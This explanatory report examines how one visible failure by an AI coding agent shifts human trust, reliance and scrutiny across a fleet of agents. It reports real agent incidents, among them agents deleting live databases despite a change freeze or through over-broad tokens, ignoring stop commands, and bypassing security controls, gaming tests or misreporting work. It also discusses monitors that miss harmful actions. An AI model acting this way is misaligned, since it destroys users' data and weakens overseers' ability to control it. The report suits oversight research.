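# How one visible AI agent failure changes human oversight of the whole fleet

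## What does it mean to oversee a fleet of agents, and what can one failure change?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands, some of which change or delete things outside the code. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and the share was 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports its own survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 91% of whom used at least two different ones.

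A fleet is a set of agents supervised by the same people or organisation, whether the agents are copies of one model or different systems. A person can follow most of what a single agent does, but with dozens they have to choose what to check. One bad failure can change how they make that choice for every agent in the fleet.

In a hypothetical case, six engineers at a software company supervise 40 coding agents. Thirty are copies of one model with the same instructions, and ten run on another developer's model. Together the agents execute about 10,000 commands a day. One afternoon, an agent assigned to clear out a test system runs a delete command using a password that also opens the live system, and destroys the customer database within seconds. The other 39 agents have done nothing unusual, but the engineers must now decide how closely to check them, both the next morning and a month later.

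Similar cases have happened in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents with AI agents. In one, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. In another, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job on a test system for the company PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing domain names, but the token also allowed changes to live data. The agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to react.

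### What overseers do

Oversight begins well before anything goes wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers set limits on an agent in advance, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. For the team with 40 agents, the daily work consists of five activities.

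- Approving single actions. The agent stops before a command, and a person allows or refuses it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions.
- Approving plans. The agent sets out its intended steps, and a person edits or accepts them before anything runs.
- Answering alarms. A monitor, often another AI model, screens each action and raises a warning or blocks it. A person then decides what to do.
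- Auditing finished work. Engineers read the code, test it, or go through a log of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited agents' actions, while 56% inspected the listing of changed lines in the code. A deleted database may leave no trace in that listing.
- Pausing agents. An engineer interrupts a task, withdraws a permission or suspends the agent. This can fail too: Wang and colleagues describe an alignment director at Meta whose stop commands had no effect while an agent deleted more than 200 of her emails. She had to get to her computer and end the process there.

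People pay more attention to some of these activities than to others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the requests to approve a single action. Part of that gap probably exists because most single commands are harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with. Anthropic responded by having an automated check review single actions instead of the user. If that check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

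People want such help because they have little time to check each command. In the invented fleet, if six engineers split 10,000 commands evenly and do nothing else for eight hours, each command gets about 17 seconds. Real teams ration their attention. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents at once, lists triage, or deciding which session needs a person next, among their working practices. Sixteen developers tried an interface built around those practices. They finished more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track, though some felt they knew the code less well. Developers also hand checking to other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers delegated review more than any other part of supervision, but kept some checks for themselves so that they would still understand the work. A person overseeing a fleet may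 therefore know an agent mainly through another agent's reports.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

"The engineers lost trust in the agents" could mean that the engineers' opinion changed or that their behaviour did. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a system will do its task properly when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is acting on the system's output, or on its silence, without checking. Scrutiny is the checking an overseer does, such as reading a command, testing a change or refusing an action.

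An engineer can't both rely on an agent and scrutinise it on the same command, but over a week and a whole fleet they can do both by approving one kind of action unchecked and studying another. Trust alone doesn't determine which they do. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as workload, time and the person's confidence in their own skill allow. After the deletion, an engineer who no longer trusts any of the agents may still click "approve" because 300 requests are waiting, while a colleague whose opinion of the agents has not changed may read every line because the company has ordered it.

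A survey of developers by Wu and colleagues counts against the assumption that people who know about agent failures check agents' actions more closely. Of the developers surveyed, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Yet 70% of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from a single point in time, so they cannot show that hearing of an incident made anyone less careful. Carelessness may instead have led some of the developers into incidents.

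People may also scrutinize one part of an agent's work but not another. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Usage records show that people both rely on agents more and intervene more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the coding agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems right, though interruptions are only a rough sign of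 scrutiny, since users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction. An organisation that counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that its experienced users had stopped supervising.

### Misuse, disuse and trust that fits the system

People can check automation too much or trust it too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for how people use automation. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when managers and designers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people left in charge.

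Lee and See describe a case of misuse and a case of disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit. The engineers with 40 agents could make both errors in one week. It would be misuse if they approved delete commands unread on Monday, and disuse if on Wednesday they shut down 39 agents that were working well. If their managers never asked how many commands six people can read, that is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it makes both other errors more likely.

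Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, and a loss of trust is excessive when it takes trust below that level. Too much trust (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and too little (distrust) can lead to disuse. If the engineers had believed that no agent could reach live data, the deletion showed they were wrong, and their trust should fall. If they had expected an occasional serious error and now decide that agents are useless, their trust has probably fallen too far.

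A person overseeing a fleet needs more than trust that is calibrated on average. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that large differences in capability should produce similarly large differences in trust, and for specificity, meaning that trust should attach to a particular part or function and change when conditions do. An engineer with specific trust might stop an agent from accessing databases but still let it write documentation. If the engineer instead has one opinion of "the agents", distrust can spread from the one that failed to others that did not.

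How much a failure changes trust also depends on what that trust was based on. Lee and See say people can base trust on the system's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Drawing on research about trust between people, they argue that trust with a single basis is fragile. An engineer who knows only that an agent has run for six months without trouble has no other basis for trusting it when it fails. Knowing about the shared password would let the engineer see what went wrong and where else it could go wrong.

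### When the agent fails and when the alarm is false

The team's monitor can also fail, and people respond to its errors differently than to an agent's. False warnings from a monitor tend to make people pay less attention to warnings, whereas an agent's failure tends to make them scrutinize agents more.

A monitor's output can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | The command would do harm | The command is harmless |
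|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises a warning | Hit | False alarm |
| The monitor raises no warning | Miss | Correct rejection |

A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a problem that triggers no warning. How many of each a team sees depends partly on the base rate, the share of checked actions that would do harm. If two of the fleet's 10,000 daily commands would do harm, the base rate is 0.02%, and at rates that low even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate.

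Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it does not. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, and the other three heard spoken alerts. One group's alerts were always right, another's included 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the third's missed 32 of the 40 real failures. When the alert was correct, students with the perfect aid responded in 0.41 seconds on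 average, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they double-checked the gauge first. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid (0.37 seconds), but they paid more attention to the gauge and did worse on the joystick task.

The theory was wrong that false alarms damage only compliance. They also hurt the joystick task while the alert was silent, which means they had damaged reliance too. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A person who checks the gauge sees at once that an alert was wrong, but may never discover a miss. The groups were small, and most people wouldn't tolerate an aid at work that errs in 40% of trials, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

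In the invented case, the deletion is an agent failure, and it is also a monitor miss if the monitor raised no warning before the delete command. Both push the engineers to read more commands themselves. Suppose that week they also, understandably, make the monitor more sensitive. It then raises many more warnings, nearly all of them false, and by the following month the engineers may be dismissing them unread. A single deletion can therefore make engineers check the agents more closely at first and pay less attention to the monitor later.

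### Which failures people see

None of this happens unless somebody notices the failure. Severe failures are often easier to notice, because a lost database stops customers from working, but they can also be hard to spot. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the company Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Smaller errors are even harder to catch. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

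Publicized failures in other people's fleets can also affect how much someone trusts their own agents. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the sources of trust, even for people who have never dealt with the system. The effect depends on how closely connected people are and whether they can link the other person's situation to their own. An engineer who reads about PocketOS and knows that her own agents hold similar access tokens has reason to make that link.

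The failures that become public are a biased sample of those that occur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the public records behind their collection may over-represent severe outcomes and seldom include failures that organisations caught internally or that nobody noticed. The two public databases they drew on had 20 and 16 incidents with "agent" in the title, but only six appeared in both. Near misses mostly stay private. Anthropic disclosed one to make the case for its automated check, which had stopped an agent from killing processes across some two thousand units of running software and tearing down training jobs on hundreds of chips.

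The same bias operates inside a fleet, where engineers find more failures when they check more commands. Suppose they read 200 commands in the week before the deletion and find one bad one, then read 2,000 in the week after and find ten. They now have ten times as many failures to talk about, even though the agents are making mistakes at the same rate.

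## How far does trust in an agent fall after one visible error?

People trust a machine less after they see it make a mistake, but in most experiments their opinion of it falls only moderately. Their choices can change more sharply, especially when they have to pick either the machine or a person for all later tasks. The engineers who lost their customer database may therefore still think the agents are fairly good but stop using them.

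### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for a collapse in trust, from five studies with 2,367 people. In three studies, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same kind of information.

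In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants saw before choosing a forecaster. Some saw the model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. Those who saw any forecasts saw 10 or 15. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that could earn them money. In the first study, participants had to use the same forecaster for all ten forecasts, each worth a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

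Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for airline passengers, so the model was always the better bet. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce betting on the human. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Those people still bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

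The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants' estimates of accuracy fell much further, but those estimates had started far too high. The table compares people who saw no forecasts with people who saw only the model's forecasts. The actual rates for the students follow from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

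| | Estimate, no forecasts seen | Estimate, model's forecasts seen | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: model within five percentiles | 47% | 28% | about 18% |
| Students: participant within five percentiles | 37% | 33% | about 14% |
| Airlines: states the model ranks perfectly, of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Airlines: states the participant ranks perfectly, of 50 | 17 | 9 | 2 |

People still overestimated the model after watching it err, so their loss of trust made their estimates of it more accurate. Their mistake was in how they compared it with themselves. In the student task, they became much less optimistic about the model but hardly less optimistic about themselves, although a task that a good model gets wrong is probably hard for a person too. In the airline task, they lowered both estimates and still expected the model to do better, but fewer of them bet on it.

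People may forgive human errors more readily because they expect humans to improve. In the four studies that included these questions, participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They also thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake by the model might surprise them more.

Earlier experiments had found that trust could fall this way even when the aid was reliable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. An explanation can help a person predict where the next error will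 come, even though it doesn't make the aid more accurate.

### Beliefs that move at half speed

A more recent experiment counts against the idea that people overreact to each error. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, for 7,200 rounds in total. In every round, the person either answered or let the assistant answer, saw the correct solution, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

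The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. In their version, a person's starting belief counts as a number of imagined past cases. After each real outcome, the belief should change by

(f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief just before the outcome, n is the number of imagined cases, and t is the number of real outcomes so far, including the new one. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent gets 80% of its tasks right, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had watched it do ten tasks. One failure should change her belief by (0 − 0.8) / (10 + 1), or about minus 7 percentage points, to 73%.

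Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about 52% as far as the rule required. At that rate, the engineer's belief would drop to about 76%. Biswas and colleagues estimated n from people's own predictions, made before each task, of what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. The 52% comes from the 3,430 belief changes that passed the strictest checks on those predictions, and looser checks gave 47% to 49%.

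That average covers successes and failures together, so it can't show whether one failure counts for more than one success. Some evidence suggests it does. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave people an aid that identified faults in a system they were supervising, and varied how long they worked with it before it failed. Failures affected people's trust, and their tendency to follow the aid without checking, more than correct recommendations did. An engineer whose trust changes slowly on average may therefore still lose more of it after one bad command than she gains after one good one.

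Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, because their benchmark assumes a fresh start with each task. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks, and poor work on one could be a good reason to expect poor work on another. Because of carry-over, people will probably also trust an agent somewhat less to write documentation after it deletes a database. This finding doesn't show whether they would trust the other 39 agents less too.

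### How choices can collapse when beliefs do not

A small change in confidence can reverse a choice when the two options are close. In the first forecasting study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. People who had seen both perform rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66. The drop in confidence in the model was less than half a point, but it was enough to remove the model's lead. Across the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

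The participants in the AI experiment chose again in every round, so they could adjust gradually. The results imply that if a person delegates half of the rounds to the AI, a 10-point fall in belief would reduce that share to about 45%. A team that can send one more command in twenty to a human reviewer will probably react in a similar way. A manager who has to decide by evening whether to keep or cancel the agents faces a choice closer to the forecasters' bet, and a modest loss of confidence could change that decision.

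People who update slowly can also lose a lot of trust if they see enough errors. In the student study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to succeed 47% of the time, but it succeeded about 18% of the time. If we assume this expectation carried as much weight as ten observed forecasts, Bayes' rule would lower it to about 30% after 15 typical forecasts, and updating at half speed would lower it to about 38%. Trust can therefore fall substantially without anyone overreacting, perhaps only because expectations started too high, and organisations that have bought 40 agents may well start with such expectations.

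How much people rely on an agent also depends on their alternatives. In the forecasting studies, participants made their own forecasts whichever way they bet, so abandoning the model took no extra effort. They were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, although this comparison is between separate studies. In the AI experiment, people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, even when they believed in the assistant equally. The six engineers don't have such an easy alternative, since they can't execute 10,000 commands a day by hand.

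None of these experiments reproduces the deletion, which was one disastrous action after months of good work. The forecasters saw 10 or 15 imperfect predictions, and the users of the AI assistant saw it fail seven times in ten on grammar, but nobody lost more than part of a small bonus. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives a reason to expect a larger fall in trust after the deletion. It hypothesizes that outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, affects how people adjust their trust. If the hypothesis holds for agents, the engineers would lose more trust over a deleted customer database than over the same mistake on an empty one.

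### Errors that people find baffling

Two equally harmful errors can also reduce trust by different amounts. When a person fails at an easy task, others reasonably conclude that he isn't very capable, because capable people seldom fail at easy tasks. Failing at a hard task is much weaker evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason the same way about AI systems, often wrongly, because a task that is easy for a person may be hard for the system.

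The study used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot model, solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but the problems the model got wrong were no harder for people than the ones it got right. In the experiment, 911 people predicted whether the model would solve one problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and then predicted again. They lowered their estimates more after the model failed on a problem that humans find easy than on a hard one. That was a mistake for this set of problems, because their difficulty for humans did not predict whether the model would solve them.

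Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had given a useless answer. The answers came in pairs that other parents had rated equally unhelpful, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable misreading of the question. In an invented example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, which is the more understandable error, or advice on brands of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger errors lowered their estimate of the chatbot's performance 80% more than those who saw the understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of parents went on to use it after seeing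 the stranger errors, and 3.3% after seeing the understandable ones.

Errors on easy tasks may not reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did significantly lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so opinions and behaviour again did not match.

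Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care whether they can tell where a tool will fail. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so a run of failures on the simple ones would have been easy to spot. The parents saw a chatbot misunderstand questions for no visible reason. This explanation fits both results and the effect of telling students why their aid might err, but nobody has yet tested it directly by varying how easily people can learn the pattern.

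Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who assumed the tool would keep performing as it did in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about themselves. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't measure how much the first error lowered bids.

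The six engineers will probably see the deletion as an elementary mistake, because any of them would have checked which database the password gave access to. They may conclude that the agent is incompetent in general, unless they trace the error to the shared password.

### Living through a failure and imagining one

People who already delegate work to agents seem to take failures more calmly than people who only imagine them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures that users described on Reddit into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction, bypassing a security control or taking a serious step without asking. They then asked 73 experienced users of agents to read scenarios for five types of failure. For each type, participants said whether they had experienced it and rated, on five-point scales, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and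 how likely they would be to delegate again.

Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from participants who had experienced the type of failure they were rating, 114 from participants who had not but thought it plausible, and 64 from participants who thought it implausible. Compared with participants who had experienced a failure, those who only found it plausible rated it 0.60 points more serious and were 0.87 points less willing to delegate again. Those who found it implausible rated it 0.84 points more serious and were 0.98 points less willing to delegate again. These estimates adjust for differences between participants and between types of failure.

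Mittal and colleagues relate this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. It also fits the AI assistant experiment, where people's beliefs moved about half as far as they had predicted. If the pattern holds in organisations, a director who reads the report on the deletion may want a harsher response than the engineers who restored the data do.

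These data are correlational, so experience may not be what makes people calmer. Users who take failures lightly may delegate more and so run into more of them. Two people who have both experienced "ignoring an instruction" may also have lost very different amounts of work. The most serious problem is that the study recruited people who used agents often, with an average of 4.73 on a five-point frequency scale. This left out people who had given up on agents, such as someone who lost a database last year and hasn't used one since. A study that included many such people might have found the opposite.

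Participants also had little experience of the worst failures. Only one of the 14 who rated the exposure of private information had experienced it, and 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, while 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to a user against the evidence. Participants were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, with an average rating of 2.14 out of 5. Experienced users may therefore be calm mostly about minor failures.

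Many users changed how they worked without giving up on the agent. One participant discarded everything an agent had done outside its task and redid the fix by hand. Afterwards, they spelled out the limits of each task and always read the list of changes before accepting them, rather than relying on the agent's summary. Yet they called the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. Another participant had agents agree on the scope before writing any code, and limited their time and number of attempts. An organisation that asked these two whether they still trusted their agents could easily miss that both had begun to supervise them more closely.

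The changes people made depended on the type of failure. When an agent had overstepped its authority, users tended to restrict its permissions, and when it had misreported its work or gamed a test, they tended to check the output themselves. Among people who had experienced a failure, rewriting the agent's instructions was the most common longer-term response, at 36% of the changes they described. People who had only imagined a failure proposed new permissions more often, while those who had experienced one leaned towards new instructions and manual checks.

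Adding an instruction, the remedy experienced users favour, may work less well than removing access for a failure like the deletion. Ignored instructions made up 13% of the failures Mittal and colleagues identified on Reddit, more than any other type except agents that kept running without making progress. Replit's agent, for instance, ignored a freeze on changes. If the engineers add a line that forbids agents to touch customer data, they depend on every agent obeying it, whereas taking away the shared password would block the same deletion even if an agent ignored the line.

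## Does distrust of one agent spread to the others?

The deletion gives the six engineers evidence about one agent, but they must also decide how far to trust the other 39. In most experiments, people who learn that one system has failed also trust other systems less, though the drop is usually smaller than for the system that failed. Researchers have seen this in how people behave with simple instruments, but for AI systems they have mostly asked people to read about a failure and then rate other systems.

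Psychologists distinguish between component-specific trust, where people judge each automated aid on its own record, and system-wide trust, where they judge the aids as one unit. Under system-wide trust, one aid's errors lower trust in all of them. The earliest experiments found component-specific trust, according to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022). In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same. Later experiments, many of them with aircraft gauges, mostly found system-wide trust.

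### One bad gauge among good ones

In an experiment reported in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges for failures while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that reported whether anything was wrong, and participants could agree with it or ignore it. According to a later summary in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability, so they trusted a perfect aid less when the other one made errors.

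With only two gauges, the bad aid was half the system. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three with perfect aids, and dropped the steering task so that participants had nothing else to do. The bad aid missed failures instead of raising false alarms, and distrust still spread. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports another four-gauge experiment, in which information and feedback about the aids helped people perform better overall. How often people agreed with the aids still suggested that their trust was largely system-wide.

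Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven never erred. The faulty aid either raised false alarms or missed failures. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms did more than misses to reduce both compliance with the aids' warnings and reliance on their silence. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark describe the same design and pattern in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013).

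False alarms probably spread more distrust than misses because they are easier to notice, as Dixon and colleagues suggested about single aids. In the invented fleet, if a monitor kept flagging one agent's harmless commands, the engineers might take its warnings about the other agents less seriously.

Researchers use "system-wide trust" for any spread of distrust from one aid to others, even when it is partial. Lopez and colleagues point out that people typically lose less trust in the reliable aids than in the faulty one. The faulty aids in these experiments also erred repeatedly, so the results show how people respond to a persistently poor system, not to a single disaster. Even partial spread can hurt performance. Bean, Rice and Keller found in a flight simulation that people who used system-wide trust performed worse with every aid, including the reliable ones.

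Making the aids easier to tell apart has had mixed results. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, gave people feedback on each component's performance. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the rest. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, half the participants worked with four drones that looked alike and half with drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. In both groups, trust in one drone affected trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues suspect that participants saw the differences but still thought of each drone as just another drone.

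### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads when people only imagine a failure. They asked 94 Americans to picture a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks drop by mistake and the pilot explains that the automation has failed but that there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). People who read about the failure also trusted the other devices less, although the story gave no information about those devices. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with a nearly full tank, and their distrust spread to devices such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes.

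The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in trust ratings in the first survey and 33% in the second, after Rice and colleagues set aside variation from other sources. These figures overstate how much distrust spread to the other devices, because they include ratings of the device that failed, which presumably fell the most.

Emotion seems to matter more than background. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that had worked. This answer explained 21% of the differences between people in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Age, income, education and knowledge of automation did not predict the loss. *System Wide Trust* (Mehta and Rice) tested the oxygen-mask story on 392 people in the United States and India and also found that emotion helped explain the effect. Participants lost trust in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight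 attendants, the maintenance manager and even the airline's chief executive. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2016) repeated the aircraft and rental-car stories with 782 people from the same two countries and again found that distrust spread.

After the deletion, distrust might likewise reach the monitor, the developer of the model and the manager who approved the purchase. But the surveys are weak evidence for that, because participants had never worked with the devices and could judge them only by the story. Rice and colleagues warn that people may not act as they say they would, and that trained pilots might answer differently from passengers. Stephen Rice co-authored all of these surveys and most of the gauge experiments, so tests by other groups deserve extra weight.

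### Why people expect the next algorithm to fail too

*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on whether people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. In the first, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

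People read about a failure by either an algorithm or a human, then rated how much they expected the next algorithm or human, respectively, to fail. In all ten main studies, expectations of failure were higher for algorithms, by between about half a point and one point. The table shows five of these studies, with the effect size *d* (the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers) in the last column. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

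| Participants and subject | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population, social security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people with a technology background, fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers, unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
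| 201 parents or parents-to-be, family benefits | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

The engineers' expertise probably won't protect them. People who had trained or worked in technology showed about the same gap as the general population. In the study of 502 people, scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms did not predict who generalised more. In a further study, the gap was clear only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with technology.

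Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people knowing how much humans differ from one another but tending to see algorithms as much the same. The 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this work in different states at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people who do it. In the statistical analysis, that difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. Participants rated similarity after predicting errors, though, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their predictions.

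An experiment that changed perceived similarity gives better evidence. Some of its 403 participants read that different contractors train the algorithms for different states, so the algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among those who had not read this. The 4.64 did not differ significantly from the average of 4.45 that a second person received from participants given the same information. They also read that the algorithms would be hard to put in one group, which comes close to being told not to generalise. A brief reminder that ten of the 40 agents run on another developer's model might have less effect.

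The gap also disappeared when a human made the final decision. In a study of 304 people, participants who had read about a failed algorithm rated the likelihood of an error by a second algorithm at 5.39 if it would decide alone. They rated the likelihood of an error at 4.30 if the algorithm would only make a first calculation for a person who then decided, about the same as the 4.60 for a person working without an algorithm. Customers who hear that an engineer approves every delete command may also be less worried about the rest of the fleet. Whether they should be depends on how many harmful commands human approvers catch.

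These studies are good evidence that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but they don't measure how far confidence in the second algorithm fell, because every participant read about a failure. Some participants may also have thought algorithms more error-prone than people before they read anything. Longoni and colleagues partly answer this objection. In three studies they told everyone that 35–40% of such calculations are inaccurate, and the gap between algorithms and people remained. The gap closed when they described the algorithms as different from one another, which is hard to explain if participants simply thought worse of all algorithms.

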